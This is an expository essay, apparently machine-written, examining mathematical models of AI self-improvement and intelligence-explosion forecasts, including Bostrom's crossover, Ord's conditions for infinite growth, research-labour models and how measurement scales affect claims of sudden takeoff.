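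The effort to improve an AI system comes from the project's own staff, from the rest of the world and eventually from the system itself. The website *Intelligence Explosion* compares a new AI system to a baby because the system would stop making progress almost immediately if it had to improve itself. People have to keep improving it until its own improvements are large enough to lead to further ones. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined.

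Suppose that each month people supply 10 units of effort and the system supplies a number equal to its capability, which starts at 1. At first, 12 units of effort raise capability by 1. The crossover comes when capability reaches 10, because the system then supplies as much effort as people do.

| Capability reached | System's share of the effort | Time if people work alone | Time with the system's help | Time with the system's help, if recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability |
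|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11 months | 7 months | 3 years |
| 100 | 91% | 10 years | 2.3 years | 76 years |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100 years | 4.5 years | 954 years |

The two middle columns of times hold recalcitrance constant, with people working alone in one and with the system's help in the other. The help brings the crossover forward by only about four months, and nothing dramatic happens there. But by the time capability reaches 1,000, the help has saved more than 95 years. Capability with the system's help soon grows almost exactly exponentially, doubling about every eight months, and has no infinite point.

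The last column shows a version of Benthall's main objection. The system still passes the crossover after three years, but its extra effort then does little more than offset the extra difficulty, so growth settles into a straight line. Passing the crossover therefore leads to a takeoff only if recalcitrance doesn't rise too quickly. Bostrom does discuss rising recalcitrance, contrary to what Benthall writes, and argues that a takeoff could still be fast despite a moderate rise if effort grew quickly enough.

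Bostrom also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. A system that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at a machine's speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Its owners could also buy more computers and run more copies of it. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group discussion of his book, one participant replied that these reserves of text and hardware were one-off gains, and that developers had probably used them up already. This objection is strong for text, because developers now train AI systems on much of the public internet long before those systems reach human level. Without such reserves, the case for a fast takeoff depends mainly on the growth of effort.

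### Models that work for a while

Bostrom's worked example contains an infinite point. It assumes that the work gets easier as the system improves, and that outside effort alone would double the system's capability every 18 months. After the crossover, the system's help shortens the next doubling to 7.5 months. Capability has risen a thousandfold just before month 18, when it becomes infinite. Bostrom immediately adds that the assumptions would fail as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner.

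Ord gives the main reply to critics who see this as predicting the impossible and then taking it back: "It's OK for a model to only have a finite domain of applicability." An exponential can closely fit the early part of an S-curve over many doublings, and Ord thinks a hyperbolic model could succeed in the same way. It would probably stop fitting after a shorter time than an exponential, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

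He also says that the model would succeed if it fit a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives, such as an exponential, and explained why growth is so fast.

We can check how much Bostrom's example depends on its infinite point by removing it. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. Growth then follows his curve for four doublings and is exponential after that. The thousandfold increase takes about 22 months instead of 18, so the forecast hardly changes. But if no doubling can take less than six months, the increase takes about five years. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on the infinite point, but it does depend on doublings becoming very short before the model fails, and proponents have to defend that assumption.

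Kurzweil doesn't believe in a literal infinity either. According to Ord, he discussed the equations in 2003 with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and preferred one that leads to doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially. Such growth is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. One of his reasons was that "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

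Some recent proponents predict a sudden takeoff without using a growth curve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Fitting thirty years of progress into three years would take a tenfold speed-up, and fitting it into three months would take a 120-fold one, both of which are finite.

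A model can also fail too early to help a proponent, which is the weakness of Ord's reply. The population formula of von Foerster and colleagues fit well over a limited range, but little growth remained when it failed. The world had 3 billion people in 1960, and the projection Thorstad cites in *Against the singularity hypothesis* shows the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100, which is less than two further doublings. If AI progress levelled off as soon after human level, AI systems would end up about four times as capable as people on whatever scale the model used, far short of the hundredfold increase in the earlier examples. Proponents therefore need a reason to think the limits are much higher.

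### How high the ceilings are

Proponents usually argue that intelligence is unlikely to reach its limit at the human level. Humans were the first species on Earth to build a civilisation, and they did so not long after they became clever enough. This suggests that humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. Even McDermott, who doubts that superintelligence is possible, agrees that it would be surprising if this minimum were also the maximum. Chalmers says that it would be surprising if the two were even close, because evolution has explored only a tiny part of the range of possible minds.

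This argument concerns the highest ceiling, the limit of intelligence itself. Ord describes several ceilings that a takeoff might reach first. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game stacked against it. Resources set a lower ceiling. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, so if using the whole galaxy would make a mind more intelligent, nobody could build that mind for a very long time.

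Other limits come from the technology in use. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of a given amount of computing power. Training data may contain little about skills that people rarely put into words, and if so, even a very intelligent system would lack those skills. The process might also stall before reaching any of these limits because of a flaw in the AI system that started it.

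A takeoff stops at the lowest limit it reaches, and the argument about evolution gives no evidence about the limits of neural networks or silicon chips. Proponents can answer that a more intelligent designer would switch to a better technology. Chalmers calls this "hill-leaping": a designer who sees a promising but distant kind of system can go straight to it, while evolution has to get there by small steps. This is a good reason to doubt that the limits of one technology are permanent, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden takeoff, because some changes of technology are slow. Ord suggests that designing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

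Benthall argues that some ceilings follow from the nature of prediction. He models an AI system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as data come in. Such a system can improve until it applies the rule perfectly and calculates as fast as its hardware allows. It can't improve its starting probabilities by thought alone, because by definition they contain whatever it didn't learn from data. To keep improving, it needs new data and better hardware, which it has to get from the outside world.

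He concludes that a system won't improve enough for an intelligence explosion by changing its own software. But he shows only that software improvement has limits, and doesn't estimate how far current systems are from them. A system that wastes 99.9% of its computing power could become a thousand times faster before it reached his limit on speed. His argument is stronger against the idea of a machine becoming superintelligent without new hardware or data than against a takeoff inside a company that keeps buying chips and collecting data, although buying chips and collecting data take time.

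### Whether Chalmers wants it both ways

The critic who posed the trilemma accuses Chalmers of wanting both the literal sense and the metaphorical one, because he describes the infinite case and then admits that it can't happen. The critic says that Chalmers must choose between them.

Chalmers's argument doesn't need the infinite case, so he isn't contradicting himself. The route from AI to AI++ requires only a limited number of generations and would be the same without the four-year example. The example can still show how speed and intelligence reinforce each other, much as Edwards's theory of polymers was useful despite its infinities.

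The objection to the metaphorical sense has little force against Chalmers either, because it relies on S-curves and he, like Good, doesn't argue for superintelligence by extending a trend. S-curves matter more for his step from AI to AI+. He supports that step partly by observing that new computing products soon become obsolete, a past pattern that could end.

The author has a better case against the name "singularity". In his later reply, Chalmers recalls how strongly the thought of human history converging on one point attracted him in the 1990s. He thought this was crucial to the singularity and was a little disappointed when later discussions paid less attention to it. The infinite case helped make the idea of a singularity attractive, but it plays no part in his argument.

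### Giving up inevitability

Proponents can drop the claim of an infinite point with little loss to their case, but they also have to drop the claim that a takeoff is inevitable. Good made that claim when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Chalmers claims only that there is a reasonable case for one if nothing intervenes. He considers the suggestion that a single AI+ system would make an explosion inevitable if it greatly valued building its successors. He thinks this may be right if that system were the first AI+, but earlier ones might stop it.

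The core of Chalmers's argument also doesn't show that the takeoff would be sudden, because it includes no timescale. To conclude that superintelligence would follow soon, he adds the assumption that AI+ systems run on hardware much faster than brains, and his cautious reading of "soon" is still "within decades". Anyone who predicts a sudden takeoff has to specify how much each generation improves and how long it takes. For a hundredfold increase within a year, gains of 10% would require 49 generations of about a week each. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, seven generations of about seven weeks each would be enough. Both forecasts are finite throughout, and observers could show them to be wrong by checking them against the dates and abilities of the systems that appear.

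## When self-improvement leads to an infinite point and when it does not

A forecast that fixes how much each generation of AI improves, and how long the improvement takes, links the pace of progress to the level already reached. Most mathematical models of self-improvement write this link as

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

Here A is the capability of AI on some scale, t is time, and dA/dt is the pace at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent p determines how much the pace increases as A grows. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2<sup>p</sup>.

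Each doubling of A requires twice the increase of the one before, but A grows 2<sup>p</sup> times as fast, so the doubling takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth is slower than exponential (linear if p = 0, for example). If p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the doubling times shrink by the same factor each time, so infinitely many of them add up to a finite total and A has an infinite point.

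Take p = 2 and k = 0.25, with A = 1 at the start and time in years. The solution is

A = 1/(1 − t/4)

A reaches 2 at year 2, 4 at year 3 and 8 at year 3.5. At year 4 the denominator is zero and A is infinite. The simplest version of the 1960 population formula is the same equation with a different k.

An exponent much closer to 1 also leads to an infinite point, but later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, set k and the starting level to 1 and wrote the exponent p as (n+1)/n, which puts the infinite point at time n. That is time 1 if p is 2, time 10 if p is 1.1, and time 100 if p is 1.01. The infinite point disappears only when p reaches 1, so in this equation any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in finite time.

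### Solomonoff's own model

Doublings of two years, one year and six months also appear in the thought experiment about digital researchers who speed up their own computers. Those round figures are Ord's simplification. The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), has two linked steps. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to c, so its price halves every four years when c is 1 and every two years when c is 2. A fixed yearly budget, R, buys more machines at the current price. The two steps combine into

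dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

where R = 1 is a budget that could buy, at the starting price, a machine workforce as large as the human one every year. When c is large, the square dominates and the equation behaves like the one with p = 2. The infinite point comes after about 4½ years if R is 1, after 11 years if the budget is a tenth of that, and after 21½ years if it is a hundredth.

Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. But in his model c doesn't reach 100 until about six weeks before the infinite point, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks. His hundredfold forecast therefore depends on the part of the curve he had most reason to distrust. A tenfold increase would be a safer forecast, since c reaches 10 more than a year before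 the infinite point, when the price is halving about every five months.

### AI systems as the research workforce

Recent forecasters get p from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

In the version for AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given stock of chips can do. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

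The contest between these two effects is easier to see in the percentage growth rate, which we get by dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δL<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>

With a fixed number of human researchers, the numerator stays the same while the denominator grows, so progress slows. Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Their labour, L, is the number of chips, C, times the work each chip can do, A, so L = CA. The growth rate is then δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Better software increases research labour but also makes further ideas harder to find. If C is fixed, the growth rate rises with A when λ is greater than β and falls when λ is less than β.

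Multiplying by A again gives the first equation, with k = δC<sup>λ</sup> and p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to AI research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains the threshold by whether each doubling of research effort produces enough AI labour for the next. Doubling effort more than doubles AI labour when r is above 1, which is more than enough to double effort again, but produces too little when r is below 1.

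The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how strongly it accelerates depends on p − 1, which equals β(r − 1). In the table, the first doubling of A always takes one year.

| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Infinite point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 71% | after 3.4 years |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 81% | after 5.3 years |
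| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 93% | after 14.9 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 100% | none |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 123% | none |

An r of 1.5 is thus compatible with an infinite point after five years or after fifteen.

Ord uses r for the exponent p, while Tadepalli and Li and colleagues use it for λ/β. The difference is easy to miss because acceleration starts at 1 on either definition. It is even harder to notice in an estimate from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), where λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The ratio is 1.386 and the exponent is 1.39, but they nearly match only because β is close to 1. Estimates of r vary a good deal, and some are below 1.

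Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1, reasoning that twice as many researchers working at once achieve at most twice as much. The estimate of 1.40 exceeds that cap. Under the cap, p can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. The worked example that becomes infinite at year 4 is therefore the most favourable case the model allows.

How AI companies use their AI systems also affects the exponent. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves part of its automated workforce from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety research. Moving a fixed share only postpones the infinite point, because it lowers k but not p. Moving a share that grows with A lowers p. With the estimates above, growth would become only exponential if the company had moved 47% of the workforce by the time A had grown tenfold, and 85% by the time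 it had grown a thousandfold.

### More workers or better ones

When A stands for efficiency, the research model describes what Ord calls an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. The AI systems become more numerous but not more intelligent, so it isn't an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence and would presumably choose the better mix of the two.

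Tadepalli is less comfortable treating research labour as one quantity. Under the model, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Greater efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because research has to wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability grows, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

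His version has a return for each kind of improvement:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

A is now a general level of AI technology. When it rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. σ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when extra work on some tasks can more easily make up for less work on others. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns from efficiency and automation are both above 1, and in the long run the smaller return determines the pace. If η is 1, the efficiency return is r. So an r above 1 is enough to keep progress accelerating only if AI can already do all of the research or is taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

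### Between exponential and singular growth

If the pace of improvement follows a power law, kA<sup>p</sup>, where A is capability, then any growth that outpaces every exponential also reaches infinity in finite time. This link comes from the choice of formula. To find what produces the infinite point, Ord replaces kA<sup>p</sup> with f(A), which can be any rule that sets the pace at each level of capability.

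The time A takes to rise by a small amount is that amount divided by the pace. If we add up these times from the starting level, A<sub>0</sub>, we get the date of the infinite point:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A<sub>0</sub> to infinity

Ord's condition for blow-up is that this total is finite. A must also be able to rise past every level, because growth stops wherever f(A) falls to zero.

The rule dA/dt = A log A does not meet the blow-up condition. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But successive doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit, so A is still finite at every date. This is doubly exponential growth, which Kurzweil preferred. If log A doubles every year and A starts at 10, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three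 and 10<sup>16</sup> after four.

Moravec came across this boundary by varying the assumptions of a model. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed. Speed then follows the p = 2 curve. He thought this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened the link between knowledge and speed. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, there is an infinite point. He was surprised to find the threshold in this range, where he had expected no infinite point.

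By 2003 he had an equation for growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an infinite point. Setting the rate of change of A to a slight variant of A log A gave a double exponential, which stays finite at all times. Squaring the logarithmic factor brought the infinite point back. Multiplying instead by the logarithm of the logarithm gives a triple exponential, which is also finite at all times, and the pattern continues.

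This makes the range between exponential and singular growth look very narrow. Ord gives one example of growth within it. If there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another, the total pace of progress is proportional to A log A. But even slight duplication of effort, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, would push growth out of this range. Ord would consider the range of little importance if improvements took effect instantly.

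### Improvement in rounds

When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the howl grows in steps, because the sound has to cross the room each time. At a distance of 30 metres each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. The steps in AI development can last months or years. A company has to find an improvement, train a new system with it and put that system to work before the system can contribute to the next improvement. Ord calls this time the generation time.

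If the generation time is fixed, there can't be an infinite point, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large. Under the rule dA/dt = A², with A = 1 at the start and time in years, A becomes infinite after exactly one year if improvements take effect continuously. If the system instead gains A² once a year, A is only 2 after one year. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and after five years it is above 3 million. This growth is roughly doubly exponential, which in the continuous equation happened only for rules close to A log A. With fixed rounds, growth is super-exponential under every rule in which the gain per round rises more than in proportion to A.

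Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the research model. They assume that research labour depends on software from some months earlier, because AI systems take time to deploy, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current software. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the infinite point for every value of r, though growth is still faster than exponential if r is above 1. With a delay of three months and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that all feedback passes through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system that can also improve itself in some ways instantly.

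### When the rounds get shorter

An infinite point becomes possible again if faster AI systems also shorten the rounds. Call the length of the nth round T<sub>n</sub> and the improvement it brings ΔA<sub>n</sub>. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

1. the sum of all the T<sub>n</sub> is finite, and
2. the sum of all the ΔA<sub>n</sub> is infinite.

He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose runner must complete infinitely many stages in a finite time. He calls the requirement on improvement the boundlessness condition. Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other.

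For self-improvement to reach an infinite point, its rounds must take a finite total time. Rounds that shrink towards zero can still fail this condition, since lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum. The improvements can grow, stay the same size or even shrink from round to round, as long as their total has no limit.

Two of Ord's examples show that whether a process has an infinite point has little to do with how fast it grows. For both, suppose that A starts at 1 and the first round lasts a month. In the first example, the nth round lasts 1/n months and multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. A goes from 1 to 2, then to 8 and 2,048, and just over two months after the start it has 620 digits. This process has no infinite point. In the second example, the rounds shrink very slightly faster, with the nth lasting 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> months, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. A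 is about 3 after two months, but this process does have an infinite point, more than eight years after the start. If the worry is a sudden takeoff, the first process is the one to worry about, even though A stays finite.

The theorem concerns generation time, which is easy to confuse with doubling time. If A goes from 8 to 2,048 in a single round, it doubles eight times. The doubling time can therefore fall towards zero while the generation time stays at, say, six months, and in that case there is no infinite point.

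### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make the rounds of self-improvement arbitrarily short. AI systems can rewrite their own scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, within seconds. But scaffolding is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the model inside stayed the same. Better methods for pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, take months to produce a better model. AI systems could also shorten training, but Ord expects rounds of every kind to have some minimum length.

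The result changes if we add a minimum round length of three months to the simplified version of Solomonoff's example. Each round doubles the speed of the digital researchers, and the first four rounds last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. Without the minimum, each later round would also take half as long as the one before, and speed would become infinite at month 48. With the minimum, every later round takes three months. At month 48 the researchers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed keeps doubling every three months.

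| Shortest possible round | Speed at month 48 | About 1,000 times the starting speed | About a million times the starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | infinite | 1.4 days before month 48 | 2 minutes before month 48 |
| 1 month | 64 | month 52 | month 62 |
| 3 months | 32 | month 63 | month 93 |
| 6 months | 16 | month 84 | month 144 |

Without a floor, most of the growth comes in the last few days, which are the least believable part. But a floor of one month delays the thousandfold increase by only about four months. As in Bostrom's example, a low floor removes the infinity but hardly changes the forecast.

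Critics of a fast takeoff therefore need both a high floor on the length of each round and a limit on how much each round achieves. If each round takes three months and doubles A, capability grows 16-fold in a year, well short of a hundredfold. If each round quadrupled A, the yearly increase would be 256-fold. And if the gains per round kept increasing, A would grow faster than any exponential despite the floor.

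### The phases of an explosion

Ord expects two kinds of limit to matter, and they needn't take effect at the same time. The floor on generation time limits the growth rate, and a ceiling limits the level that A can reach. If each round improves A by a constant factor, he thinks an intelligence explosion could go through these phases:

- **Phase 0:** people do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
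- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential in this phase.
- **Phase 2:** generation times reach their floor. A grows exponentially again, now at the pace of machines.
- **Phase 3:** A nears its ceiling and levels off, as on an S-curve.

In Solomonoff's example with the three-month floor, phase 1 lasts 42 months and brings only three doublings. If the ceiling is about a million times the starting level, nearly all of the other seventeen doublings come in phase 2, at a steady rate, and take a little over four years. The acceleration itself contributes little of the growth, but it matters because it shortens the doubling time from two years to three months.

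A super-exponential model could describe phase 1 well, but it would fail once the generation time stopped falling. The fit would start to worsen before then, because the growth rate must rise more and more slowly as it approaches its new level. Someone who claims that such a model is useful for a limited time can make the claim more definite by naming the loop whose rounds are getting shorter and saying how short they can become, both of which observers can check. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

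### What early measurements can't settle

If researchers measured the pace of AI progress over several years and found that p was above 1, they could not conclude that an infinite point lay ahead, even if their data contained no noise. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and their measurements would cover only the levels that AI had already passed through. The conditions on generation times and improvements can't be confirmed from past measurements either, for the same reason.

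Suppose A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, and an analyst observes it rising from 100 to 10,000. The logarithm doubles, so the growth rate rises 200-fold while A rises 100-fold. An analyst who assumes a power law would calculate p = 1.15 and forecast an infinite point. If the observed rise took a year, the forecast date would be about 54 weeks after the last observation. A would actually be about 170 million on that date, so the forecast of infinity would be wrong, although it would have been right to prepare for a dramatic year.

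The error can also go the other way. In the most realistic version of Moravec's 1999 model, people add to knowledge at a steady pace, and computers add to it in proportion to their speed. If V is the computers' contribution as a multiple of the human one, it follows

dV/dt = V(1 + V)

in suitable units of time. While V is small, this is almost exactly exponential, and once V is large it behaves like the p = 2 equation. Let the doubling time be two years when people work alone. When computers contribute a sixteenth as much as people do, the next doubling takes 22 months, and the locally measured exponent is only 1.06. Extending that exponent would put the infinite point 46 years away, but in the model it is only about eight years away. Computers don't match the human contribution until two years before it.

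Even a clear rise in growth rates doesn't imply an infinite point. Ord imagines a capability measure, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If growth rates kept rising in equal steps, A would follow roughly e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with t in months, which is super-exponential but has no infinite point. A would still grow a thousandfold in about a year.

Ord counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the exponent is changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. The evidence is weakest when the exponent is close to 1, because small differences there decide the long-run outcome and measurements of AI capability are rough.

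The threshold also matters less for safety than its mathematical importance suggests. Ord's one-off tenfold speed-up of research leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, but progress could be dangerously fast without accelerating further. If capability had been doubling every two years, it would then double every 2.4 months and grow a thousandfold in two years. In the simplified example, Solomonoff's digital researchers need almost four years for the same increase with no minimum doubling time, and more than five years with a minimum of three months.

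## Whether "sudden" has a meaning without an agreed measure of intelligence

Every growth rate in these models is a growth rate of A, a number representing an AI system's capability. A forecast that A will rise a thousandfold in two years is meaningful only if someone can say what A measures and how to assign the numbers. Critics doubt that anyone can do this for intelligence. If they are right, it is unclear what a "sudden" rise in intelligence would mean.

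People who agree that intelligence is real still disagree about what it is. AI researchers mostly avoid the question by testing systems on many separate tasks. Ord cites an exception, the researcher François Chollet, who thinks intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. On that view, intelligence should be measured as capability per unit of input, such as training data or computing power. Suppose one system plays fifty games well after a million practice matches at each, and another plays ten games well after an hour of practice at each. The first is more capable, but Chollet might well call the second more intelligent.

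Even people who settled that dispute would have to decide how much each skill counts before they could rank a system that is better at some things and worse at others. AI companies already have this problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scores 137 on a broad capability index where o3 scores 149. Which system is ahead, let alone by how much, therefore depends on the measure. Much of o3's ability comes from a later stage of training, which pretraining loss doesn't capture.

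An agreed ranking still wouldn't show how far apart the systems are. Geologists rank minerals by which can scratch which, and on the resulting Mohs scale topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. The difference in hardness between diamond and corundum is much larger than that between corundum and topaz, but the ranks don't show this. An IQ score similarly records a person's position among other people, so no score corresponds to "a hundred times as intelligent as the average person".

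Believers in a singularity often put numbers on the growth of intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad cites Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, who set their minimum target at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Under Moore's law, with one doubling every two years, computing hardware improves by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. Thorstad accepts the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but he asks what notion of intelligence could make it true that machine intelligence has grown by the same factor and still be useful to someone predicting a singularity.

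The objection can go further. Suppose we score each record-breaking AI system by how many years after the first one it appeared. These scores preserve the ranking, and on this scale progress is always one unit a year, even during a takeoff. If all we have is a ranking, we can turn any rising curve into any other by changing the scores, so "accelerating" describes our choice of scores rather than the systems.

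### Chess ratings

Chess skill has an agreed test, which is playing games, and a well-established scale, the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred to one.

The table follows a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year.

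| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds against the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Measured in Elo points, the program improves linearly. Its odds grow exponentially, doubling about every 14 months, while its expected score flattens out like the top of an S-curve. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, multiplied and shifted by constants so that the numbers resemble an older rating system. Ord complains that papers describe chess AI as improving "only" linearly, in contrast to other fields, when the same results could be reported as exponential progress. He doesn't think it is clear which description is right.

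The claim that AI progress is linear or flattening out also depends on the choice of scale, so the measurement objection counts against confident pessimism as much as against forecasts of an explosion.

### What survives a change of scale

Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale. A measure whose monthly growth rate keeps rising in equal steps, as in Ord's example of 10%, 20% and 30%, outgrows every exponential. Its logarithm rises roughly as the square of the time elapsed, which is slower than exponential. The logarithm grows by about 20% a month after ten months and only 10% a month after twenty. Two analysts who agree on every test result could therefore disagree about whether percentage growth is rising or falling if one uses the original measure and the other uses its logarithm.

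An infinite point is harder to remove by changing the measure. If a quantity exceeds every limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. If one of two similar measures satisfies the blow-up condition, the test for an infinite point, so does the other. The same holds when improvement comes in rounds, because a change of scale doesn't alter how long the rounds take.

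This answers part of the objection, since researchers can ask whether a model has an infinite point without first choosing between a scale and its logarithm. But they learn little from the answer about suddenness. Suppose a chess program's odds of winning follow 1/(1 − t/4), with t in years. The odds and the program's Elo rating both become infinite at year 4, but the program has gained only about 1,270 points a day before that, and about 3,240 a second before. Progress that looks explosive in the odds would therefore look ordinary in the ratings until the last second.

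Some quantities also have more natural units than intelligence does. A new program that does the same job with half the chips is twice as efficient, whatever scale we use for intelligence. Tadepalli uses this kind of efficiency in his model of AI research. He concedes that the general level of AI technology has no natural units, so data can't determine how strongly efficiency, automation and the difficulty of new ideas each depend on it. Squaring all his technology levels would halve each of these dependences but leave their ratios, such as the returns to AI research, unchanged. The condition for an explosion depends only on those ratios, which researchers can estimate without a scale of intelligence.

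### Harmless infinities

When two measures aren't similar, one can become infinite while the other stays finite. In the chess table, odds could rise without limit while the expected score never passes 100%. A program that always won would have infinite odds, even though always winning is possible.

Ord's main example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its one-hour tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. At the start, the mean time between failures is 10 hours. It rises to 20 hours after five months, 100 after nine months, and 1,000 three days before the end of the tenth month. At the end of that month the system stops failing, and the mean time between failures is infinite.

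The time between failures is 100/(10 − t) hours, with t in months, which is hyperbolic growth. An analyst who plotted only this time would measure an exponent of exactly 2, which the standard research model reaches only in its most favourable case. Over the same period, reliability rises from 90% to 100% in ten equal steps.

Physicists call an infinity that comes only from the choice of coordinates a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and it took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removed it. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remained. Ord applies the term to an infinite time between failures, which he says comes from how we measure.

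He applies the same reasoning to efficiency. Even with effectively unlimited computing power, AI systems might perform no better than people in areas where nobody has a clean way to grade the answers, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose solutions a program can check. A measure of efficiency could then reach infinity without superintelligence appearing.

### Time horizons

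The most commonly cited measure in this debate is the time horizon from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then runs an AI system on the same tasks and finds the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The system usually works several times faster than the person, and the horizon does not measure how long it can run unattended.

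Hours look like natural units, which is the appeal of the measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show how it connects to something like an Elo rating. The version of the method they take as their baseline assumes

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α is the ability of the AI system, and β reflects how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. The chance is one half when log<sub>2</sub>(t) equals α/β, so the horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>. Each fixed gain in ability therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. A chart on which horizons grow exponentially is also a chart on which ability grows in a straight line, just as with odds and Elo points.

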